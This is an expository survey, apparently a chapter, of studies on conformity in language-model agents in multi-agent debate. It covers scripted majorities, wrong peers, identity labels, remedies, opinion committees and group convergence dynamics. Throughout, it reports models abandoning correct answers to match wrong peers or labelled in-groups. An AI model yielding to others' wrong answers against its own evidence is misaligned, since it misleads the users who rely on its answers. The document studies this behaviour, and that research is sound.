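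### Scripted majorities

Researchers can also study peer influence by writing the peers' answers in advance. This design follows an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in 1951. A student sat with seven actors and said which of three lines was as long as a line on a card. On 12 of the 18 trials, all the actors gave the same wrong answer before the student spoke. Students gave the actors' wrong answer on about a third of those trials, while people who did the task without actors made errors on less than 1% of them.

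In interviews afterwards, some students said they had known the right answer but had not wanted to stand out. Others had thought they must be misjudging the lines. Both groups gave the same public answers, so only the interviews distinguished them. Language models present a similar problem, since some agents that yield still encode the premise they gave up.

In the language-model version, the prompt lists answers from invented participants before the model gives its own. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. The models filled in missing words that had no single right answer, as in "the surgeon remained ______ throughout the long operation". Each model first completed each of ten sentences 100 times,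 which showed the range of words it used without seeing other answers.

The model then chose from four words, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked a particular word. That word was always the less popular of two that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou were comparing. If s₀ is the share of runs in which the model picks the word alone, and sₙ the share after n participants have picked it, the conformity shift is

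Δₙ = sₙ − s₀.

When ten participants chose a word that the model also used fairly often by itself, the share of runs in which the model chose that word rose by an average of 49 percentage points, for example from 20% to 69%. The rise was 30 points for a word that the model had never produced but that meant nearly the same as its most frequent choice, 24 points for a word with a partly similar meaning, and zero for a word that gave the sentence a largely different meaning.

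When ten participants chose a word that the model already used, Gemini 3.8 Flash moved towards it the most, by 73 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 the least, by 33. But no model moved by more than 2 points towards a word with a distant meaning.

When one of these models ends on its peers' answer, that answer was probably already within or near the range of answers it gives on its own. The final answer may be evidence of the model's disposition but little evidence of which answer a particular agent gave first. But the test used only ten sentences, and the invented participants gave no arguments that might have made a distant answer attractive.

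### When the peers are plainly wrong

Tests with right and wrong answers show how often a model abandons an answer it gets right alone. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports the largest such test, on 23 open-weight models, all much smaller than the leading commercial systems. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models switched to it on 22.8% of the MMLU general-knowledge questions they had answered correctly alone. The rate was 54.8% on GPQA, which has harder science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts without giving answer choices.

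Hussain and Nielbo did not re-ask the models without peers, so these rates may include some changes that would have happened anyway. Random changes cannot explain most of them, because when models abandoned correct answers on SimpleQA, they switched to the exact wrong answer their peers had stated 88% of the time. Lucky guesses are a bigger problem, since a model has little basis for keeping a guess. To reduce their influence, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that a model had kept against a single wrong peer. Four peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

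Such rates limit how well an observer can infer an agent's first answer from its final one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to start with the correct answer or the majority's wrong one, and never abandons the majority's answer. If it ends on the wrong answer, the chance that it started there is 1/(1 + c), where c is the rate at which agents that start with the correct answer switch to the majority's. That chance is 81% at the MMLU rate and 58% at the SimpleQA rate, which is only slightly above the 50% the observer assumed before seeing the final answer.

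Earlier studies had found the same effect in older models. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that studied confidence in debate) found it in four families of small models, on factual and opinion questions. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) added a history between the agents. Its benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 reasoning questions and five procedures. In three of them, the model answers alone, after six peers who are all right, or after six who are all wrong. In the two longer ones, the peers answer several earlier questions correctly and then get the last one wrong, or the reverse.

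Of the questions it had answered correctly alone, GPT-4o got 24% wrong when peers with no history gave wrong answers, and 38% wrong when those peers had been right before. The largest Llama 3.1 model got only 10% wrong when peers with no history gave wrong answers, but 43% wrong when peers with a record of errors gave the correct answer. Influence can therefore push an agent away from an answer it shares with its peers, and an observer who looks only for movement towards the group would miss these changes.

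### What makes an agent more likely to yield

Zhu and colleagues found that models yielded more often when they had given their first answer a lower probability. Hussain and Nielbo found that models also conformed more in subjects where they were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects of MMLU. Model size did not predict conformity within the range of sizes they tested.

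Hao and colleagues found only a weak link between confidence and conformity. For GPT-4o, the average probability of the first answer was 86% among agents that later conformed and 89% among those that never changed. The number of peers on each side predicted harmful conformity well, while confidence and similar features did no better than chance. The two results may differ because Hao and colleagues measured probability after the model had written out its reasoning, by which point the answer usually follows from the text. They also looked only at questions on which the copies had disagreed, which excluded the cases where the model was surest.

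More peers generally have more influence, up to a point. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, one wrong peer overturned 11% of correct MMLU answers and four overturned 23%. In the frontier models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested, the average shift grew as the number of participants rose to five, then hardly changed between five and ten. Asch had found that influence on people levelled off similarly, at about three peers.

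What peers write also affects whether an agent conforms. Hussain and Nielbo found that a one-line reason slightly increased conformity, while on every test a claim to be certain reduced it in at least 21 of the 23 models. Zhu and colleagues had found in 2024 that confident peers were more persuasive, so the effect of confidence may depend on the models or on the exact phrasing.

Hao and colleagues varied the explanation that a single peer gave for a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 64% of cases when it came with no explanation, and in 78% when it came with empty text about how the option "fits the overall context of the question". A plausible but false argument about the question itself raised the figure to 87%. The empty text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the answer than no explanation did, and it made little difference to Qwen3-Plus. The false argument persuaded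 all three models most often. Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates are far higher than in an ordinary debate.

Weaker agents can supply such arguments in a live debate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, mixed three older models of different ability and let them exchange explanations for two rounds. When one Llama-3.1-8B agent debated two weaker Mistral-7B agents on MMLU, the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 40% to 28%. Other mixtures improved, including a group with one agent from each model, which rose from 58% to 63%.

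### Who the peers are said to be

A short label describing the peers can change how often a model adopts their answer, even when the answer stays the same. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on questions that each had answered correctly alone. Seven peers then gave the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the prompt placed the peers in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it placed them in another group.

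The groups were AI systems and humans, different families of models, or "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The colours carried no information, yet a majority from the other colour persuaded the models only 4.2% of the time. Human majorities were the exception among outsiders. They persuaded the models 11.8% of the time, which Soffer and colleagues could not distinguish from the rate for majorities with no group label. A claimed qualification had a larger effect. Models followed wrong peers 19.6% of the time when the prompt described the peers as "safety-aligned", and 6.2% when it said they were not.

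Soffer and colleagues also let one of the seven peers give the correct answer. In people, a single ally removes most of the pressure to conform. In the models, the ally made no difference when it belonged to the same group as the majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group, the models followed the wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time. Hussain and Nielbo, who used no labels, found that one correct peer among four lowered conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. Their ally faced three opponents instead of six, which may explain part of the difference.

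In the earlier calculation, an agent that ends on the majority's wrong answer has an 86% chance of having started with that answer if the majority is from its own group, and a 93% chance if the majority is from another group. An observer who sees the answers but not the labels in the prompt cannot tell which figure applies.

### An agent's own answer and its peer's

Most debate prompts also label which of the earlier answers is the agent's own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied the effect of this label with two measures that apply only when an agent and its peer disagreed in the previous round. They define conformity as the probability that the agent's new answer matches the peer's previous answer, and obstinacy as the probability that it matches the agent's own previous answer. Neither measure controls for how the agent would have answered if it were simply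 asked again.

To explain the gap between them, Choi and colleagues extended their counting model of belief. In the original version, an agent adds one to its count for every answer it sees. In the new version it adds a weight w_self for its own previous answer and a weight w_peer for its peer's. If b_self and b_peer are its earlier counts for the two answers, and T is the total of all its counts after the update, then

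Conformity − Obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / T.

In this example, an agent's next answer depends on what it already favoured and on the weight it gives each answer, which reflects only whose answer it was. Suppose the agent starts with counts of 3 for A and 2 for B, and picks each answer with a probability proportional to its count. It has just answered A, while its peer answered B. If it gives its own answer a weight of 1 and its peer's a weight of 3, the counts become 4 and 5. The agent now has a 44% chance of repeating A and a 56% chance of switching to B, although it favoured A before. If both answers had a weight of 2, the counts would be 5 and 4, and it would still favour A.

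Choi and colleagues made the weights equal by removing the labels, so the agent couldn't tell which answer was its own. They call the resulting change in the gap the identity bias coefficient. In the example it is 2/9, or 22 percentage points. The coefficient was positive, meaning that the labels had shifted the agent towards its peer's answer, in 18 of 20 combinations of five models and four tests. The largest effect was in Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. With labels, it took its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%.

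Hiding the labels also seems to improve the changes agents make. For the same model and questions, agents left a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often, but accepted a correction only 15% less often. Most other combinations of model and questions tended in the same direction.

Removing the labels that show who gave each answer does not make the agents' first answers easier to recover. With labels, Qwen2.5-32B's new answer was about four times as likely to be its peer's old answer as its own, so an observer who knew the two opening answers, but not who gave which, would do best to guess that the agent had switched. Without labels, the new answer carries almost no information about which one the agent started with, as expected from copies of the same model that cannot recognise their own earlier replies.

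### Remedies that also block corrections

Researchers have proposed several prompts to make agents less conformist. Hussain and Nielbo examined how these prompts affect agents when their peers are right. They measured Resistance, the share of correct answers a model keeps when a unanimous group gives a wrong answer, and Receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when a unanimous group gives the right one. Without any of these prompts, the 23 models averaged 74.9% Resistance and 59.6% Receptivity on MMLU.

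| Remedy | What it adds | Change in Resistance (points) | Change in Receptivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | A dissenter with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | A summary in place of the peers' separate answers | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | A persona meant to encourage independence | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | A request to reflect on the answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |
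| Anchored Reconsideration | An instruction to change only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first | Step-by-step work before the answer | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Zhu and colleagues proposed the first two remedies, Weng and colleagues the next two, and Hussain and Nielbo the last two. On each of the three tests, the results for no remedy and for the five remedies without step-by-step work lie close to a single falling line. These remedies make models keep more correct answers mainly by making them keep more answers, right or wrong. Hussain and Nielbo's explanation is that when the prompt gives a model only its own answer and its peers' answers to go on, an instruction can favour one side or the other but cannot reveal which is right.

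Hao and colleagues reached a similar result with a different prompt, in which they told GPT-4o not to change its answer unless it could find a concrete error in that answer. They used the prompt in the fifth of cases where the agent seemed most likely to follow its peers. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

Unlike the other remedies, which raise either Resistance or Receptivity and lower the other, step-by-step reasoning can sometimes raise both, because it can supply evidence that the peers did not. Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects into 20 in which a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend mostly on recall. Reasoning raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6 in the first set, but did not clearly change either in the second. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it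 raised one and lowered the other, as the other remedies did.

Hussain and Nielbo drew this division after seeing the pattern, which makes it weaker evidence, although an independent rater who knew only the rule sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The gain in Receptivity is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the GPQA result to the models' low accuracy there (37%), since a failed derivation doesn't help a model judge a peer's answer. Stronger models that can complete those derivations might therefore gain on GPQA too.

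In tests by Soffer and colleagues, asking for reasoning cut conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. This reduces the peers' influence on the last answer, but it may not bring that answer closer to the first one. An agent that first replied quickly and then works through the problem may change its answer because of its own calculation. Its last answer is then better evidence of what the model concludes when it reasons than of what it first said.

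## How often final answers match first answers

Agents often abandoned their first answers in the debates described so far. The strongest evidence that agents keep their first answers comes from opinion questions, where no calculation can show which agent is right. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) put 50 such questions to committees of two or three recent models. Members ended on the option they had first chosen in 92% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the committee.

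### Committees that argue but keep their answers

The questions came from international surveys, and one was whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each committee member first answered alone, choosing one of the survey's options and writing a paragraph to explain its choice. Members then replied to one another for four turns in committees of two and five turns in committees of three. Some committees consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some mixed three GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

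The prompt at each turn included a friendly, hostile or neutral instruction. The friendly instruction was to look for common ground, the hostile one was to stress-test every position and not agree just to be agreeable, and the neutral one did not mention tone. Along with its reply, the member reported how far it agreed with its peer's message and its current view on the original question. The peers saw only the reply. Qian analysed these debates in five layers.

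| Layer | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| A | How far a member says it agrees with its peer's message | "Strongly agree" in 71–96% of friendly replies and 10–19% of hostile ones |
| B | How far another model, which cannot see the member's own label, thinks the reply agrees | Same label as the member's in 82–92% of replies |
| C | Whether the member's option changed since its previous turn | Changed in 4–5% of turns |
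| D | The probabilities a model gives to each option and to endorsing its earlier position | The option it holds stays above 90% on average |
| E | Whether the member's last option matches its first | Unchanged in 92–97% of comparisons |

Tone therefore had a large effect on how members responded to each other's messages and little effect on their answers. Two members may choose the same option for different reasons, so they can argue about the reasons without changing their answers. In one hostile exchange, Terra objected to Inkling's claim that a university education is a fundamental right, though both had completely disagreed that university matters more for boys. Inkling conceded the point and rewrote its position but kept the same answer.

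Most of the switches happened when a member gave in to an objection. When a peer leaned towards disagreement and the member then strongly agreed with that peer, the member changed its option every time in the all-GPT committees and 55% of the time in the mixed ones. There were only 16 to 20 such turns in each type of committee. In one such turn, Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue", Inkling replied that this could sound like an evasion of the survey's question, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". Terra defended same-sex relationships both before and after the switch, so it mainly changed its mind about which option expressed that view.

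### How much the members disagreed

The figure of 92% to 97% includes members whose peers agreed with them from the start. Under neutral instructions, members strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered. If 90% of members started in agreement with their peers and never changed their answers, 95% of final answers would match first answers even if the other 10% of members, who faced disagreement, switched half the time.

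Qian's counts suggest that committee members usually kept their answers even after a peer's reply leaned towards disagreement. After such replies, members changed their option in about 25% of turns in committees of Terra copies, 22% in mixed GPT committees and 12% in committees with open-weight models, compared with an overall average of 4% to 5%.

In a further test, Qian privately instructed one member of a mixed pair to oppose the message it was answering. The other member then leaned towards disagreement in 76% of its replies, compared with 26% in the ordinary debates, but changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4%. Opposition alone therefore seems to have little effect on which option a model chooses. However, the prompt still showed the opposing member's initial answer, so the other member could often have seen that the two had agreed at first.

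The wording of the prompt may also have kept answers stable, since members were told not to change their position merely because they were asked to report it. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o agents to reconsider, 37% of the answers changed even without peers.

### What the answer probabilities show

With the open-weight models, Qian could measure shifts too small to change the chosen option. Before a member took its turn, Qian sent the model the same discussion in a separate request, asked for a single option letter and recorded the probability of each letter. On average, Qwen gave the option it already held a probability of 92.1% before one turn and 95.5% before its next. For Inkling, the figures were 96.3% and 96.9%.

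A matching final answer may not reflect a firm view, because the prompt already contained the model's own earlier answer and the model may have been repeating it. When Qwen saw only the question, it gave its initial answer an average probability of 45.9%. Once that answer was in the prompt, the average was 93.0%. Inkling's rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. The later prompt also contained the peer's contribution, so the model's own answer may not account for the whole rise.

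The 45.9% figure is not exactly the chance that Qwen would choose the same option if asked again from scratch, because the members reasoned before they answered in the debate, while the separate requests turned reasoning off. The low figure still suggests that Qwen's first answers were less settled than its later probabilities imply. A final answer in these debates is good evidence of what a member said first, but it may be weaker evidence of what the model tends to answer.

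The other probability test isolates the effect of an argument better. Qian showed the model its earlier position and asked how far it still agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7. The prompt also included either the peer's actual argument or a neutral sentence about the moderator and the time, repeated to about the same length. When both members leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the neutral text and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's fell only from 6.97 to 6.84. The arguments thus somewhat reduced Qwen's agreement with its earlier position, usually without making it choose another option.

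### Revision rates on moral dilemmas

Answers were much less stable in an earlier study of moral disputes, and their stability varied widely between models. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing those on which human commenters had disagreed most. A model could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or say it needed more information.

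GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which all now have successors, debated in pairs. Both models in a pair gave their verdicts at the same time. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and tried again, until they agreed or reached the four-round limit.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen reported how often each model revised its first verdict across all 1,000 dilemmas. In more than half of these, the two models agreed immediately, so neither had a chance to revise. Dividing each model's revision rate by the share of dilemmas that went past the first round gives a better estimate of how often it revised its verdict when the two disagreed.

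| Model | Opponent | Revised, all dilemmas | Revised, disputed dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.3% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 | 41.2% | 89% |

If GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first and later reached the same verdict, that verdict was almost certainly GPT-4.1's original one. Gemini's original verdict was probably different, but little else about it can be inferred from the agreement. The study had no condition in which a model answered again without a debate, so Gemini might have made some of its revisions without an opponent.

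When the prompt made consensus as important as a correct verdict, all three models revised their answers more often, but GPT-4.1 still revised least.

Speaking order mattered more. In another set of debates, the models took turns, so the second read the first's verdict before giving its own. Nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round when Claude went first, compared with 66% when the models answered at the same time and about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. GPT-4.1 readily adopted Claude's verdict if it had not yet stated its own, but it rarely gave up a verdict it had already stated. When it adopted Claude's verdict, a transcript would show no revision by GPT-4.1, because its opening verdict already reflected what Claude had said.

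A model's opening verdict can differ from its usual judgment even when it hasn't seen a peer's answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also asked each model about the same dilemmas three times outside any debate. Gemini sided with the poster in about 27% of these solo answers, but in 51% to 52% of its opening verdicts in the simultaneous debates. Its solo rates hardly varied between runs, so the debate instructions probably caused most of the difference. Gemini's opening verdict matched its solo verdict on the same dilemma only about 54% of the time, compared with 71% to 78% for Claude and 85% to 87% for GPT-4.1.

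### Replaying human discussions of a logic puzzle

Agents may be even less likely to keep a starting answer that someone else chose for them. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this with the Wason card task, a logic puzzle. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides might be A, K, 4 and 7. The solver has to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

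The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Many people pick the 4 instead of the 7, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

Shao created one agent for each participant in 100 groups of people who had discussed this puzzle in an online chat. Each agent received the answer its participant had given before the discussion. In the main version, Shao instructed each agent to reason from that answer and defend it, and repeated the answer in the prompt at every turn. The agents did not receive the solution or the other participants' starting answers. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either chat or reasoning mode.

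Of the 45 human groups in which every participant posted at least one message, 51% ended in full agreement. The agent versions of these groups did so in 85% of runs in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Across all 100 human groups, only 24% ended in full agreement, but that count includes people who never posted and whose last recorded answers may have been out of date.

Despite the instructions, only 35% of agents in chat mode and 17% in reasoning mode kept the answer they were given. Only 11% of agents started with the correct cards, but 58% in chat mode and 85% in reasoning mode ended with them, compared with 33% of the human participants. The model could often solve the puzzle, and many agents abandoned an answer the model probably would not have given by itself.

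### Agreement without any contact

The agents could have agreed because they influenced one another or because they found the same solution separately. To find out which, Shao reran the groups with the peers' messages hidden and compared them with groups that had the same number of turns but could see the messages.

| Mode | Peers' messages | Full agreement | On the correct answer | On a wrong answer |
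|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Hidden | 31% | 26% | 5% |
| Chat | Visible | 87% | 55% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Hidden | 91% | 91% | 0% |
| Reasoning | Visible | 100% | 88% | 12% |

In chat mode, most of the agreement depended on agents exchanging messages. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed without exchanging any, so unanimity among those agents is poor evidence that they influenced each other. Messages still affected some outcomes in reasoning mode, because groups agreed on a wrong answer only when they could see each other's messages.

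Copies of one model can also agree because they make the same mistake. Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle but kept its logic. In reasoning mode, 99% of groups still agreed, 74% on a wrong answer and 25% on the correct one. In chat mode, 43% agreed on a wrong answer and 37% on the correct one.

The agents may each have misread the unfamiliar version in the same way, or one agent's error may have spread to the others. Shao did not run the reworded puzzle with messages hidden, so it is unclear which happened. Either way, the agreement did not indicate that the answer was right.

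### Opinions compared with solvable questions

Qian's and Shao's studies differ in who chose the starting answers as well as in the kind of question, so their results don't by themselves show that agents keep their opinions but give up wrong answers to puzzles. Qian's members defended positions they had produced themselves, while Shao's agents defended positions that came from other people and were usually wrong.

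Both studies included the agent's starting answer in the prompt, so being able to see it does not explain the difference. Still, an agent can be more likely to choose an answer that is labelled as its own. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) swapped the labels on an agent's previous reply and a peer's reply without changing the text. In three small open models, labelling a reply as the agent's own multiplied the odds that the agent chose that reply's answer over the other by 2.1 to 3.7. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Choi and colleagues that such labels usually shift agents towards their peers. The two teams tested mostly different models. Batra and colleagues also measured the answer before the agent had written any new reasoning, and the label may have a different effect once the agent writes a full reply.

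Batra and colleagues also used one procedure to compare types of question. Three copies of a model answered 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety, either seeing each other's replies or working alone for the same number of turns. For Qwen3.5-9B, seeing the others' replies raised the rate of unanimous answers by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs, 34 on public policy and 20 on academic reasoning problems. The increase was close to zero on moral questions with an obvious answer, where the copies already agreed.

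In that test, opinions moved towards agreement more than answers to solvable problems did. Shao found a hint of the opposite in a small additional study, in which agents replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring. Students with and without experience of job hunting began with different opinions, and discussion brought the two groups much closer together. In two of the three versions of the replay, the agents' opinions converged only about a third as much as the students' had. With 20 students and one run per version, this result could easily be due to chance.

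Whether final answers match first answers therefore seems to depend more on whether the agents disagree at the start, and whether an agent's starting answer is one its model would normally give, than on whether the question has a correct answer. Qian's members often agreed from the start and had chosen their own positions, both of which would favour stability.

Counting only groups that started out divided shows more clearly how far final answers can depart from first ones. Batra and colleagues looked at groups of three that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, on questions with a reference answer. The final answer was the original majority's in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. Two of the three agents end on their first answer when the majority wins, but only one does when the minority wins, so at most 58% to 61% of the agents in these groups finished on their first answer.

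## Groups that settle on answers their members did not favour

When those divided groups of three became unanimous, the agreed answer was usually still the one most of the agents had first favoured. With more agents and more rounds, a slight leaning can grow into near-unanimity. Under some conditions, a group even settles on an answer that most of its members would not have picked alone.

### From a slight majority to near-unanimity

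Imagine a large group choosing between A and B. In each round, every agent looks at three random peers and adopts the answer that at least two of them hold. If a share x of the group holds A, all three peers hold A with probability x³, and exactly two do with probability 3x²(1 − x). Adding these gives A's expected share in the next round:

3x² − 2x³.

A group that starts with 55% on A moves to 57%, 61%, 66%, 74%, 83%, 92% and 98% over seven rounds. A group that starts at 51% takes 11 rounds to reach 98%, and one that starts at 70% passes 99% in four.

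The final answers don't show how weak the group's initial leaning was. In a group of 1,000, initial majorities of 60% and 95% would both leave nobody on B after seven rounds. The result of a large vote can also conceal a narrow margin, but the tally still records it. Here even a full count of the final answers would not show the initial margin, because the agents have changed their answers.

A large group still ends on the answer that more agents held at first, because the group moves towards A if more than 50% of agents start with A and towards B if fewer do. In a small group, a few chance draws of peers can lead to the other answer instead.

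### Agreement without instructions

Language models often follow a majority even when nobody asks them to. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Giordano De Marzo's team tested ten Claude, GPT and Llama models. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw everyone else's current option and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds, no reward and no request to agree. Most models tended to choose the more popular option, and a small lead could grow until the whole group shared one choice.

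Agreement became very unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest tested. The more capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups. All three models date from 2024.

Agents have little to give up when the options mean nothing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, applied a similar procedure to 100 pairs of opposing options, most of them political or social, and nine models. They found that one curve fits almost all of the models' choices. Let m be the number of agents on A minus the number on B, divided by the size of the group, so that m is 1 when all hold A and −1 when all hold B. The chance that the next agent chooses A is

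P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the agent's own bias towards A.

Take β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent of this kind chooses A 69% of the time when its peers are evenly divided. A large group of such agents can nevertheless come to rest in either of two states, with about 99% on A or about 94% on B. If more than about 29% start on A, the group moves to A. Otherwise it moves to B and can stay there for a very long time, although every member leans towards A. Two resting states exist only if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough:

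|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, this limit is about 0.27.

De Marzo and colleagues saw groups settle on an answer their members did not favour when 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the group always moved to self-identification. When 10 agents started on self-identification and 40 on biological sex classification, some runs ended on each option. When the split was 5 to 45, nearly all runs ended on biological sex classification. But groups of the same model always chose "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting split. According to the fitted values, groups could get stuck on the option they were biased against in more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

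The researchers chose the starting split in these runs. A large group whose members give their own first answers would rarely start so far from its bias, but a small one sometimes would. If each of five agents has a 69% chance of starting on A, at most one will start there about 3% of the time. The prompt also left out the agent's own previous choice. Qian found that models become much more likely to give an answer once the prompt shows it as their own, so agents in an ordinary debate probably stay closer to their first answers.

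### A game of matching words

Those groups settled on an answer that went against their members' bias only because they had started with it. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that some groups settled on such an answer even when every agent made its own first choice.

Their agents played the naming game, which researchers use to study how conventions such as shared names arise. At each step, two random agents each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's memory holds its last five encounters, including both words and the points. The model has to say what "Player 1" should play, and the prompt does not mention that the player belongs to a larger group.

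Flint and colleagues measured a model's individual preference by giving it the prompt with an empty memory and recording the probability of each word. They then did the same for every other possible memory. Two words and up to five encounters allow 1,365 memories in total, so they could store all the probabilities and simulate large groups without calling the model at every step. The simulations closely matched live runs.

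The study covered four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B) and 11 word pairs with social meaning. In groups of 24 copies of one model, interaction had three kinds of effect:

- It amplified a leaning. Llama and GPT-4o agents that initially favoured "Mexican" over "American" agreed on "Mexican" more often than their first choices would suggest.
- It created a leaning. Agents of the same two models showed no preference between "White" and "African" with an empty memory, but their groups agreed on "African" more often.
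- It reversed a leaning. Agents that initially favoured "straight" over "gay" tended to agree on "gay".

Which answer a group settled on also depended on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", individual agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies, yet Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

The research group had already found in 2025 that agents playing this game settle on shared words, and that a collective preference can appear when individual agents have none. The newer study also found the reversals and measured how the effects change with the number of agents.

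### How a reversal can arise

Amplification only enlarges the lead of whichever option is ahead, so it cannot produce a reversal by itself. Flint and colleagues compared their results with a simpler version of the naming game, in which an agent that knows both words chooses between them with a fixed probability, and groups only amplify their members' initial bias. A language model's probabilities change with the contents of its memory, and not necessarily evenly for the two words.

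An invented rule shows how this can turn a group around. An agent with no memory picks A 60% of the time. After a match, it repeats the word that matched. After a mismatch, it picks B 80% of the time, whichever word it had used itself. If a share x of a large group picks A, then x² of the agents will match on A and 2x(1 − x) will have a mismatch. The share that picks A next time is therefore

x² + 0.2 × 2x(1 − x) = 0.4x + 0.6x².

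A falls from 60% to 46%, 31%, 18%, 9% and 4%. Every agent favoured A when it had no other information, but the group settles on B because each mismatch pushes agents towards B, and the opening rounds produce many mismatches.

Llama's reversal seems to work in a similar way. According to the study's 2025 preprint, when nearly all agents in a very large Llama group say "straight", the few exceptions spread and the agreement breaks down, but when nearly all say "gay", the exceptions die out. For GPT-4o, agreement on either word would last once a group had reached it, so the outcome depends on the early exchanges.

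The group overturned the preference that the model showed with an empty memory. After several mismatches, the same model may favour the other word, so the members may well favour the group's word by the time they settle on it. An agent that earns points for matching also has a reason to choose the word it expects from its partner. The final word is then partly a prediction of what others will do, which a debate prompt for the best answer does not call for.

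### The effect of group size

Larger groups make more predictable choices. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 agreed on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 every time. An observer who sees one group of 1,000 agree on "African" might wrongly infer that its members had strongly favoured the word from the start.

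In small groups, a word that gains an early lead by chance quickly fills most agents' memories. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the first choices and reflects the members' initial preferences. In larger groups, these early chance effects tend to cancel out, and the outcome depends more on how agents respond to matches and mismatches.

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Size can also determine whether a group reverses its members' preference. Llama agents individually favoured "straight", but their groups turned towards "gay" only when they had six or more agents, so a test on groups of five would have missed the reversal. The researchers simulated up to a million agents, according to Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London.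 In the same account, Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, concluded that testing a single group size is not enough.

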